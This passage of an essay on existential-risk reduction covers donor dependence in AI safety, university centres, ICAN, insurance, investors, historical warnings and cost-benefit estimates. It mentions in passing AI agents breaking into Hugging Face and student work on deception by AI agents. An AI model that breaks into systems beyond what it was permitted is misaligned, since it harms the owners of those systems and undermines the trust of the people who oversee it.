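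That is evidence of a brain drain, though not yet of a massive one, and the interviews ended too soon to show the full effect.

Other funders have filled part of the gap. In April 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) announced a consortium with up to $10.2 million, less than MacArthur used to give in an average year. Its first open call drew nearly 500 applications, and it funded 12 of them with $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). One grant, of $491,000, pays for modelling the effects of nuclear war. Many of the rejected proposals were probably weak, but only about one in 40 applications was funded, so a new donor with $1 million would likely find something worth supporting.

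### Dependence on a few rich donors

AI safety could suffer a larger funding shock than nuclear work did, because it relies heavily on a few large donors. Moskovitz is the main source of Coefficient Giving's money, and he and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also supplied all $63 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026. Such funding can end suddenly. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, so did a fund that had promised about $160 million in grants, much of it for work on existential risk.

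Critics also worry about conflicts of interest. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. The OpenAI Foundation, the second-largest funder on Manifund's list, owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June it said it was finalising AI grants, but by November it had not published them, so outsiders can't tell whether it funds anyone who might embarrass the company.

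Funding can also discourage dissent even when no donor asks for silence. When Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk* in 2021, they said senior scholars had told them privately that people could lose their funding for criticising leading figures in effective altruism. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation because it objected to the recipient's public statements. A donor is entitled to do that, but it may make other grantees less willing to speak openly.

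The best reply is that much of this work would otherwise have no money, as the slow replacement of MacArthur's funding suggests. Some donors also fund work that could hurt their own investments. Tallinn's stated priorities, for example, include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. And some funders have tried to protect their independence. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving now donates its shares in the AI and biosecurity companies it backs to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their staff, and none of its more than a dozen donors is dominant. It still expected to raise around $100 million in 2026.

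Giving away shares removes a financial motive, but only more funders with different views can help a researcher whose ideas don't convince one wealthy couple's advisers. In the meantime, a grant that lasts several years gives its recipient more freedom to disagree than one that must be renewed every year.

### Universities

Universities decide what students can study and which subjects scholars can build careers in. Most centres that work on catastrophe cover a single threat, but Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) describes two that cover several. Tallinn, the astrophysicist Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price started one of them, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, in 2012. In 2025 the centre launched a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience. The first class had about 30 students from 14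 countries, with backgrounds including mathematics, medicine and politics. They have been moving into finance, the civil service and think tanks. The centre plans to take its first PhD students in 2027.

The Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago, which the physicist Daniel Holz founded, offers an undergraduate class called "Are we doomed?" Since 2022, more than 100 students have taken part in its ten-week summer programme, which has covered topics such as wastewater monitoring and deception by AI agents.

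These programmes are too young for anyone to know whether they reduce risk. Their effect depends largely on what the students would have done otherwise. A programme may lead someone who would have gone into advertising to choose a different career. A student who was already going to join the civil service gains some knowledge, which could matter a great deal if she later helps to write a risk register. The centres could learn more by comparing their students, five years later, with applicants they narrowly rejected.

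Cambridge researchers have also worked inside government agencies, on arms control and online regulation among other subjects. Researchers there can find out which decisions are coming up and what officials need to know before they make them. Max Crowley and colleagues tested a less intensive approach in a randomised trial, published in 2021, that connected congressional offices with researchers who study child maltreatment. Those offices introduced over a fifth more bills that referred to research evidence than the other offices. Few attempts to influence policy have evidence even this strong, though a bill that mentions research isn't always a good bill, and most bills never become law.

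The Cambridge centre has also taken part in role-playing exercises with military leaders to show them how easily their decisions can make conflict more likely. Its director, S. M. Amadae, was struck by how easy it was to persuade them to buy more types of weapons.

### How ICAN got a treaty

Campaign groups can choose how to present a problem and which governments to approach first. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), launched in Australia in 2007, differed from most earlier disarmament groups on both. It copied the successful campaign against landmines by talking about burns, radiation and overwhelmed hospitals instead of the military balance. It also concentrated on the many governments without nuclear weapons, because they could write a treaty without waiting for the nine that had them.

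Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013 and 2014, and 158 states attended the last one. Austria then asked governments to pledge to work for a ban, and more than 120 did. The UN's permanent disarmament forum in Geneva works by consensus, so supporters of a ban went to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly voted in December 2016 to open negotiations. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, with only the Netherlands against. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) won that year's Nobel Peace Prize.

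The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) deserves only part of the credit for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, since the Red Cross and Austrian and Mexican diplomats did much of the work. The nuclear-armed states couldn't veto the treaty, but they stayed away from the negotiations, and none of them has dismantled a warhead because of it.

The campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons has had some smaller effects. The largest Dutch pension fund, ABP, announced in 2018 that it would sell its shares in makers of nuclear weapons. The treaty's scientific advisers also called for a new UN study of the effects of nuclear war, and the General Assembly created a panel to carry it out, due to report in 2027. Governments that reject the treaty can still use the panel's findings, so the study may turn out to be the campaign's most useful result.

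### When insurance makes a client safer

Insurers decide whom to cover, at what price and on what conditions. Insurance can also make clients careless because the insurer will pay for the damage, which is known as moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Trout works for an AI insurer, which did not fund the research but could gain from its proposals.

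Insurance is most useful when a company could cause more damage than it could pay for. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets could cause a $1 trillion disaster, and a $50 million safety measure would cut the chance of that by 0.1 percentage points. On average, the measure would prevent $1 billion of damage but save the company only $10 million, because the company can't lose more than it owns. An insurer that had to pay for the first $100 billion of damage would save $100 million on average, so it could offer a premium discount larger than the cost of the measure. If its cover stopped at $20 billion, it would save only $20 million, which is too little to justify that discount.

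Insurers can inspect clients, charge risky ones more, make them bear part of any loss or refuse to cover them. Cyber insurers, for example, often require a second proof of identity at login. These methods work badly when an insurer can't tell careful clients from careless ones, or when it sets prices too low to win business from rivals.

Insurers have a mixed record on unfamiliar risks. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet claims on American cyber policies that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. Insurers had evidently priced the total risk well, although that doesn't show they made any client safer. But property and cyber insurers lost heavily in the COVID-19 pandemic because they had not recognised that a pandemic could affect them. An AI catastrophe could easily surprise them in the same way.

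Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent for insuring against catastrophe. In the 1950s no American insurer would cover a reactor accident alone, so insurers formed pools to share the risk. Each large reactor must now carry $500 million of cover. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at other operators' plants, especially the worst-run ones.

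After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear plant operators set up their own inspectorate, and an insurer they jointly own came to use its ratings in setting premiums. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in 1990. Government regulators also became stricter after the accident, so insurance explains only part of the fall. The law caps the industry's liability at roughly $16 billion, whereas the Fukushima disaster of 2011 cost well over $100 billion, so the incentive is weakest for the very worst accidents.

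For AI, Trout wants governments to make leading developers buy large amounts of insurance against a few kinds of catastrophe, preferably from one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. A developer couldn't use an insurer that it owned alone, because it would still bear the risk itself. Joint ownership would give the insurer access to the industry's experts, who understand the technology best, but the companies would then be judging one another. Insurers can't price the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim, so insurance could reduce existential risk only by preventing smaller disasters with the same causes.

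### Investors

Divestment means selling shares in companies that do harm, but the evidence that it changes what those companies do is poor. When a university sells its oil shares, somebody else buys them. The oil company is harmed only if so many investors refuse its shares that raising new money becomes more expensive. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that ethical divestment had raised the cost of capital for the companies it targeted by 0.0044 percentage points, or $44,000 a year on a $1 billion project.

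Supporters answer that divestment works by making an industry disreputable, which could cost it political friends. That is possible, but much harder to test.

Refusing to lend new money seems more effective. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee found that when banks adopted policies against financing coal, the coal companies that depended on them borrowed less and were more likely to close plants. According to Physics Today, a researcher at the Cambridge centre has developed a bond-index project that would help large investors avoid financing fossil fuels or AI.

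Shareholders who keep their shares can press companies to change. Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li examined 2,152 attempts by one large investor to change the environmental, social or governance practices of American companies between 1999 and 2009, and found that about 18% succeeded. In a well-known case in 2021, a small fund called Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with about 0.02% of the shares, because big pension funds and asset managers voted with it. Exxon later promised net-zero emissions from its own operations, but it also expanded its oil business by buying a shale producer for about $60 billion.

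Outside shareholders have little power over some of the largest AI developers. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders control most of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, so other shareholders can't outvote them. Investors in a young AI company have the most influence before they hand over any money, when they can still insist on a board seat or an outside safety audit.

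## Why do expert warnings often go unheeded, and what has turned some into policy?

*A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) recounts how the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius uncovered the basic principles of human-caused climate change in 1896. Governments signed the first climate treaty 96 years later, and emissions have still not clearly begun to fall. In 1974 two chemists in California warned that gases used in spray cans would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to cut those gases 13 years later and have since almost eliminated them. Both warnings were right, so their accuracy can't explain why governments responded so differently.

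### Five obstacles

The European Leadership Network's 2025 handbook, by Kinninmont and colleagues, lists five obstacles: geopolitical competition, vested interests, short-termism, unsuitable bureaucracies and denial. The list comes from discussions among people working on the four threats, and nobody has measured how much each obstacle matters.

Geopolitical competition makes governments reluctant to accept limits that a rival might ignore. It also worsens the free-rider problem, since everyone enjoys a safer world whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose a country with 1% of the world's population could spend $1 billion on a measure that saves the world $20 billion, with everyone benefiting equally. The country would get back only $200 million, so it would lose $800 million. If 100 such countries each paid for such a measure, every one of them would gain $19 billion, but each could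 still save $800 million by dropping out while the others kept paying.

Individuals behave similarly. The handbook cites an Ipsos survey of 50 countries in which 80% of people agreed that the world was heading for climate disaster without urgent action, and 72% said they were already doing everything they could.

Groups that would lose from change resist it. The International Energy Agency found in 2023 that oil and gas companies provided only 1% of the world's investment in clean energy, and that four of them provided 60% of that 1%.

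Voters are partly responsible for governments' short-termism. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, cited by Kinninmont and colleagues, suspects that voters reward governments less for preventing a crisis than for responding to one. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found evidence of this in American elections. In their 2009 study, voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though a dollar of preparedness prevented an estimated $15 of later damage.

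Bureaucracies can block a good idea because it falls outside every ministry's mandate. Denial is another obstacle, and it is harder to fix than ignorance because some people reject a warning, or even a solution, whatever the evidence. For example, many people refused COVID-19 vaccines that worked.

### Does fear of extinction make people less willing to prevent it?

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, add a more surprising obstacle. They built a mathematical model in which believing in extinction risk makes people impatient, and impatient people invest less in the future. The reasoning runs as follows:

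1. People value a future benefit less if they may not live to enjoy it. To a selfish person with a 1% chance of dying each year, a benefit 50 years away is worth 0.99^50, or about 60%, of the same benefit today.
2. People who care as much about their descendants as about themselves have a kind of insurance. If births keep pace with deaths, somebody in the family will be there to enjoy the benefit, so their own death no longer makes it less valuable.
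3. Extinction cancels the insurance, because it kills the descendants too. With an extinction risk of M each year, a benefit t years away is worth only (1 − M)^t of its present value, however much people love their children.
4. If people come to believe that M is higher, they give the future less weight.
5. Preventing extinction costs money now and pays off later, so they do less of it, and the danger grows.

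A rational planner would approve a project that returns 1.5 times its cost in 50 years if the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, because the return is worth 1.43 times the cost today. If the risk is 1% a year, the return is worth only 0.91 times the cost, and the planner would reject the project.

That works for a railway, but I think the argument is much weaker for prevention itself.

Growiec and Prettner calculate how impatient people become, but not how much they would then spend on reducing the risk. A larger risk also makes the same proportional cut more valuable. Suppose people already discount the future by 5% a year for other reasons, a typical figure in economic models. By a rough calculation, permanently halving an extinction risk of 0.1% a year is worth about 0.2 years of present well-being to them, while halving a risk of 1% is worth about 1.5 years. Higher estimates of the danger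 therefore make prevention more attractive to them, until the risk reaches about 7% a year.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. People who believe a measure will work can approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. This is a good reason to present a remedy along with a warning, and it fits the email experiment in which frightening messages about climate change reduced the number of signatures.

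### The ozone layer

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could damage the ozone layer. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when cheap alternatives already existed. International talks moved slowly until May 1985, when British scientists reported that the springtime ozone layer over Antarctica had thinned by about a third.

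The largest producer, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it expected to sell the replacements. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The negotiators acted before scientists had established what was causing the Antarctic hole. Governments later agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

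The Montreal Protocol also dealt with free riders. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay to phase the chemicals out. Every UN member has now joined. Fossil fuels are a much harder case, because they account for far more than 2% of an oil company's revenue.

### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific was two and a half times as powerful as expected. Radioactive fallout landed on Marshall Islanders and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The following year the geneticist Hermann Muller, who had shown that radiation causes mutations, signed a manifesto with Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warning that hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the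 Cold War could talk from 1957 onwards. Beard and Bronson credit these meetings with vital background work for the test ban.

From 1958, researchers in St Louis collected children's baby teeth and found that levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, rose with testing. This made the danger feel personal, but public alarm alone did not produce a treaty. The Soviet Union broke an informal pause in testing in 1961, and the United States followed.

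The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a stronger reason to agree on a test ban. They still could not settle how many inspections would be needed to detect underground tests, so the treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

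### The nuclear freeze movement

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and voters in eight of nine states approved freeze proposals that November. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but neither government adopted the policy.

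Arms control nevertheless revived, and a 1987 treaty removed 2,692 intermediate-range missiles from service. Scholars disagree about what led to the treaty. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit, and the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues that protest helped push the Reagan administration into talks. Beth Fischer, another political scientist, puts more weight on Reagan's own fear of nuclear war, which grew after a dangerous scare in November 1983. Reagan's admirers credit his military build-up, and others credit Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985.

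Beard and Bronson cite the scientists who warned of nuclear winter. Carl Sagan described the danger in *Parade*, a popular Sunday magazine, in October 1983, before the research appeared in *Science*. Many colleagues objected to the publicity, and critics thought the models primitive. Gorbachev later told Reagan that Sagan had been a major influence, but a diplomatic compliment is weak evidence that his warning changed policy.

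The timing suggests that protest did more to start negotiations than to finish them. Reagan opened talks on intermediate-range missiles in 1981, amid large protests in Europe. The Soviet delegation walked out two years later, and agreement came only under Gorbachev.

### Meselson and biological weapons

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent the summer of 1963 at the US arms control agency, where he learned that one attraction of biological weapons was their low cost. He concluded that this was a reason to give them up. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it had nothing to gain from showing poorer countries a cheap way to kill as many people.

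In 1967 Meselson helped deliver a petition from about 5,000 scientists asking President Johnson to review the policy. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and Congress began asking questions about chemical and biological weapons. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, whom Meselson knew from Harvard, became Richard Nixon's national security adviser. Meselson sent him papers making the case, and the government carried out a review.

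Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on them, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. Meselson's argument succeeded partly because American commanders doubted they needed the weapons. The Soviet Union secretly broke the convention, and Meselson later led the team that traced the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak to a military plant.

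### Asteroids

In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Many scientists had assumed that nature changes only gradually, but the later discovery of a huge crater in Mexico helped change their minds. Congress asked NASA to study the danger of asteroid impacts, and in 1992 a NASA panel recommended a telescope survey. Two years later, people around the world watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth.

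Even a precise request from the right authority can fail without enough funding. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years, and it reached that target slightly late on about $4 million a year. In 2005 Congress set a harder target, 90% of those wider than 140 metres by 2020, but did not provide enough money. NASA had found fewer than half by the deadline.

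### Mirror life

Scientists first warned against mirror life in 1992, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). Mirror bacteria would be built from reversed versions of life's molecules, so immune systems, antibiotics and natural predators might not stop them. The warning had little effect, and the EU, the United States and China funded work towards mirror organisms, in some cases as recently as 2019.

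A second warning, about mirror organisms, got much further towards becoming policy. In December 2024 a group of scientists published an article in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. Some of them had hoped to create mirror organisms but changed their minds after examining the risks. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times opinion article by organisers of a meeting on the subject, describes the response. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium. In March 2026 the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers recommended a global forum to develop rules, and in September scientists met in Singapore to discuss them.

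The firmest action so far came from the United States in July 2026. A footnote in its new policy on dangerous research extends the ban on federal funding to the creation of mirror organisms, according to Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). Institutions must monitor some research that the government doesn't fund, and those that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). But no binding global ban exists, and many privately funded laboratories remain free to try to create mirror organisms.

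The danger is still hypothetical. Nobody can confirm it without making the organism, and experts quoted by Ireland think that would take another 10–30 years. Nobody is known to be trying, so researchers have given up very little so far by holding back. It is harder to decide where research should stop. Mirror molecules already help to treat dialysis patients, and in 2026 researchers in Minnesota assembled an ordinary, non-mirror synthetic cell that could grow and divide for a few generations. Combining the two lines of research could bring mirror life closer. The Singapore organisers want scrutiny to increase in stages as research approaches a self-replicating organism.

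### Pandemic plans before COVID-19

Governments had plenty of warning about pandemics. A 2017 World Bank paper described a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which money arrives during an outbreak and disappears after it. The United States followed this pattern. It handed out about 85 million N95 respirators from its stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. The White House set up a global health security team after the Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, then merged it into other offices in 2018.

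In 2019 American officials rehearsed for an influenza pandemic starting in China and found shortages of equipment and confusion about who was in charge. That September an international board set up by the WHO and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50–80 million people. A month later the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries in the world. Both later recorded more COVID-19 deaths per person than most other rich countries. Britain's detailed plan was for influenza, and its public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

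Cost is a poor reason to ignore warnings about pandemics. In 2016 an international commission estimated that better preparation would cost $4.5 billion a year. The International Monetary Fund later estimated that COVID-19 would cost the world economy over $12 trillion by 2024, more than 2,600 times that annual amount. Some earlier preparation did help. Donors founded the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) after the Ebola epidemic, and by January 2020 it was funding COVID-19 vaccines.

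### What the successes share

Four features recur in the successful cases, but the failures had some of them too:

| Case | Specific request | Who could grant it | Affordable substitute | Moment of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Cut CFCs | A few producing countries | Other chemicals | Antarctic hole, 1985 |
| Test ban | Stop tests that spread fallout | Kennedy and Khrushchev | Underground tests | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 |
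| Biological weapons | End the American programme | Nixon | Nuclear weapons | Sheep deaths, 1968 |
| Asteroid survey | Find 90% of the largest | Congress and NASA | None needed | Comet impact, 1994 |
| Mirror life (partial success) | Don't create or fund it | Research funders | Mirror molecules | None beyond the warning |
| Nuclear freeze (not adopted) | Halt the arms race | Reagan and Soviet leaders | None that Reagan accepted | Rallies, 1982 |
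| Pandemic plans (failure) | Many, some with a price | Scattered across governments | Cheap preparation | SARS, influenza, Ebola |

Attention is the least convincing explanation for why some warnings are heeded and others aren't. Pandemic planners had three frightening outbreaks to point to in the 12 years from 2003, while mirror life has never hurt anyone. A specific request isn't enough either, since pandemic experts had estimated what their proposals would cost and the freeze campaign's demand was short enough to fit on a ballot paper.

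Having a decision-maker with the authority to act seems more important. Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme on his own authority, whereas preparing for a pandemic requires action by health ministries, finance ministries and hospitals in nearly 200 countries. But experts who reach the right person can still fail to persuade them. In June 1945 scientists working on the atomic bomb urged the US government not to use it on Japan without warning, and suggested a public demonstration instead. Officials rejected the advice.

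An affordable substitute made agreement easier in the ozone, test ban and biological weapons cases, because the people giving something up could still get most of what they wanted. Pandemic preparation was also affordable compared with the damage, but it is harder to sustain because governments have to pay for it every year. Stockpiled respirators expire, whereas a factory that has switched away from CFCs has little reason to switch back. The first asteroid survey also needed yearly funding, but the amount was very small, and Congress could check progress by counting the asteroids found. Pandemic planners could copy this with a public target for usable respirators and a budget that lasts several years.

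These are a few famous cases, and warnings that had all four features but failed may be poorly documented. The pattern is therefore more useful for finding the weak point in a campaign than for predicting whether it will succeed.

### Two accounts of how to proceed

Kinninmont and colleagues group solutions under six headings: concepts, campaigning, collaboration, crafting institutions, changing calculations (mainly incentives) and channelling technologies. The ozone case used all six, from Molina and Rowland's idea to trade restrictions and new chemicals. Their handbook doesn't rank the six, so a campaigner might start with whichever is missing. For synthetic DNA, screening software exists and many suppliers want compulsory rules, but a law is still missing.

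Constitutional protections for future generations can also make lawsuits possible. The handbook reports that 86 national constitutions now contain such protections in some form. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court relied partly on one when it ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden to later years. The government responded by raising its 2030 target for cutting emissions from 55% to 65%. Many of these clauses are vague, however, and they have little effect where courts can't enforce them.

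The historian Michael Bess, in *Planet in Peril*, puts his faith in small, deliberate steps that accumulate. He notes that Western Europe went from the ruins of a world war to the Maastricht Treaty in about four decades, and that environmentalists changed much of the economy without winning everyone over. In the book's opening chapter, *Introduction* (Bess, 2022), he blames competition between states for the limited success of earlier efforts, including the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic weapons.

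Bess (2022), in *Do It Now*, proposes steps he considers politically achievable within two decades. On climate, he wants small groups of countries to make pacts with incentives and mutual checks. These pacts would not need every government's consent, as deals at the annual UN climate conference do. He also recommends contingency plans for nuclear war, affordable pandemic precautions and a federal Office for Emerging Biotechnology. *Constructive Moves on the International Front for the Next 25 Years* (2022), the next chapter, proposes similar offices abroad, a bioweapons pact with inspections, a treaty on AI and cyberwarfare, and limits on the veto in the UN Security Council.

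The veto reform looks least achievable, because amending the UN Charter requires the consent of all five countries that hold a veto. A biotechnology office is much easier to create, since one government can do it alone and others can copy it if it works.

Bess's advice on AI has held up least well. In 2022 he thought the immediate task was to prepare for mass unemployment and that the harder problem of controlling AI was three to five decades away, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four years later. Gradual reform on the scale of European integration may be too slow for AI, so steps that a single government or company can take now are more valuable.

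## How do the options compare in cost and effect?

A government that accepts a warning still has to decide how much to spend on the threat, and a donor has to decide which threat to address first. Both have to compare measures that differ widely in cost and effect, usually without good data on either.

### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

One popular method judges a problem by its scale (how much good solving it would do), its neglectedness (how few resources it already receives) and its tractability (how much further effort would achieve). With strict definitions, the three multiply into an estimate of cost-effectiveness:

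good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional rise in resources) × (proportional rise in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The factors on the right are, in order, scale, tractability and neglectedness. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* defines tractability as the share of a problem that doubling its resources would solve. This share might be 1% where progress is slow and 10% or more where it is easy.

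Suppose that solving a problem completely would save 100 million lives on average, that the world spends $1 billion a year on it, and that doubling this spending would solve 1% of it. A gift of $1 million raises spending by 0.1%, so it solves about 0.001% of the problem and saves about 1,000 lives, at a cost of about $1,000 per life.

Many people skip the formula and score each problem on each criterion instead. According to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, this can lead to double counting. If nobody works on a threat, it gets a high score for neglectedness. The same fact may also raise its score for scale, because the threat is still large only for lack of work, and for tractability, because nobody has tried the obvious remedies.

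People using the method can also mistake average effects for marginal ones. If the first $10 million spent on a problem saved 10,000 lives, the average cost was $1,000 per life. But if that money paid for all the easy projects, the next $10 million might save only 100 lives, at $100,000 each. The average can also understate the effect of more money. A campaign for a new law may achieve nothing until it has nearly enough votes, so the last donation could be worth far more than the average one.

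Comparing specific actions avoids some of these problems. More than 50 researchers and policymakers helped the Global Priorities Project narrow over 100 proposals to three for *Existential Risk* (2017). The criteria included impact and ease of progress. The three proposals were rules for research on reflecting sunlight, international exercises for engineered pandemics, and building diplomatic support for reducing existential risk. None was specifically about AI, although Ord considers it the largest risk.

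### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Governments routinely put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death, for instance when they set safety standards for cars. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the same method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI:

1. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for the three threats combine to a risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade.
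2. A package of American measures, including better protective equipment, pathogen monitoring, arms control and AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
3. They judge that the package would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.
4. A catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so this saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average.
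5. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
6. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years, because the benefit comes later than the cost, reduces it to $646 billion.

The package passes the cost-benefit test because its $646 billion benefit exceeds its $400 billion cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive. With inputs that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is about $8 trillion, 20 times the cost.

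The third step is the weakest because the 0.1-point reduction in risk is an assumption, not an estimate derived from evidence about the measures. The package would break even with a reduction of about 0.06 points. A reduction of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter of the total risk, which is a lot to expect from one country.

Pandemic measures make up over 90% of the costs Shulman and Thornley itemise, with at most $10 billion each for AI and nuclear war. A few very effective AI projects could therefore make the whole package pass a cost-benefit test even if much of the pandemic spending were wasteful. Shulman and Thornley also defend the pandemic spending separately. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. This argument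 is more convincing because it relies on a pandemic that has already happened.

The AI estimate is out of date because private donors alone now give AI safety more than the $1 billion a year in the package. Further money probably achieves less than it would have when the field had almost no funding.

### The price of preventing extinction by disease

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, compared the cost of preventing extinction with the cost of preventing smaller biological attacks. They considered one measure, bringing every country's health system up to minimum international standards, and priced it at about $250 billion for a century. Their formula is:

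cost per life-year saved = C ÷ (N × L × R)

C is the cost, N the expected number of events in a century, L the life-years lost in each, and R the fraction of the risk that the measure removes. If one attack per century kills 10,000 to 100,000 people and the measure reduces that risk by 20%, each life-year saved costs $250,000 to $2.5 million.

For extinction they assumed a reduction of only 1%, because anyone who designed such a pathogen would try to make it resist treatment. But L is then enormous. If 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth at any time for the next 1.6 million years, extinction costs about 10^16 life-years. To estimate N, they tried three approaches:

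| Basis of the estimate | Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per life-year, counting future generations fully | Cost per life-year, discounting the future at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal survey at a 2008 conference | 0.05–2% | $0.13–$5 | $1,300–$52,000 |
| Accidents and misuse in pathogen research | 0.00016–0.008% | $31–$1,600 | $330,000–$16 million |
| Extrapolation from past attacks and wars | 0.005–0.014% | $18–$50 | $190,000–$500,000 |

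Rich countries often consider $100,000 a reasonable price for a year of healthy life. Preventing extinction easily meets that standard if future generations count fully. If the future is discounted, prevention meets it only under the survey's estimates, which came from people who had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes. The other two estimates may be too low because they rely on past experience, which doesn't reflect advances in biotechnology.

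The comparison leaves out ordinary pandemics, which may be the best reason to pay for the measure. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a World Bank estimate that better health systems would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. If there would otherwise be one pandemic per century as deadly as COVID-19, with 20 million deaths, and each victim lost ten years of life, the measure would save 40 million life-years at about $6,000 each. This estimate excludes any benefit from preventing extinction.

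### How much of national income to spend on AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much people should give up now to improve their own chance of surviving advanced AI. The best amount follows from this equation:

share of income spent on safety ÷ share consumed = responsiveness × risk × value of life

Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of one year's consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or about 180 times the average person's annual consumption of $56,000. With a responsiveness of 0.01 and a 1% risk, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of national income.

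Responsiveness depends on how much people already spend, so Jones also built a fuller model. It assumes that the risk of extinction over ten years is 1%, that safety work could eliminate at most half of that risk, and that spending a year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

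Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. A government should not necessarily spend the average, because each run calculates the best amount as if the true risk were known, and a government has to choose one budget without knowing it.

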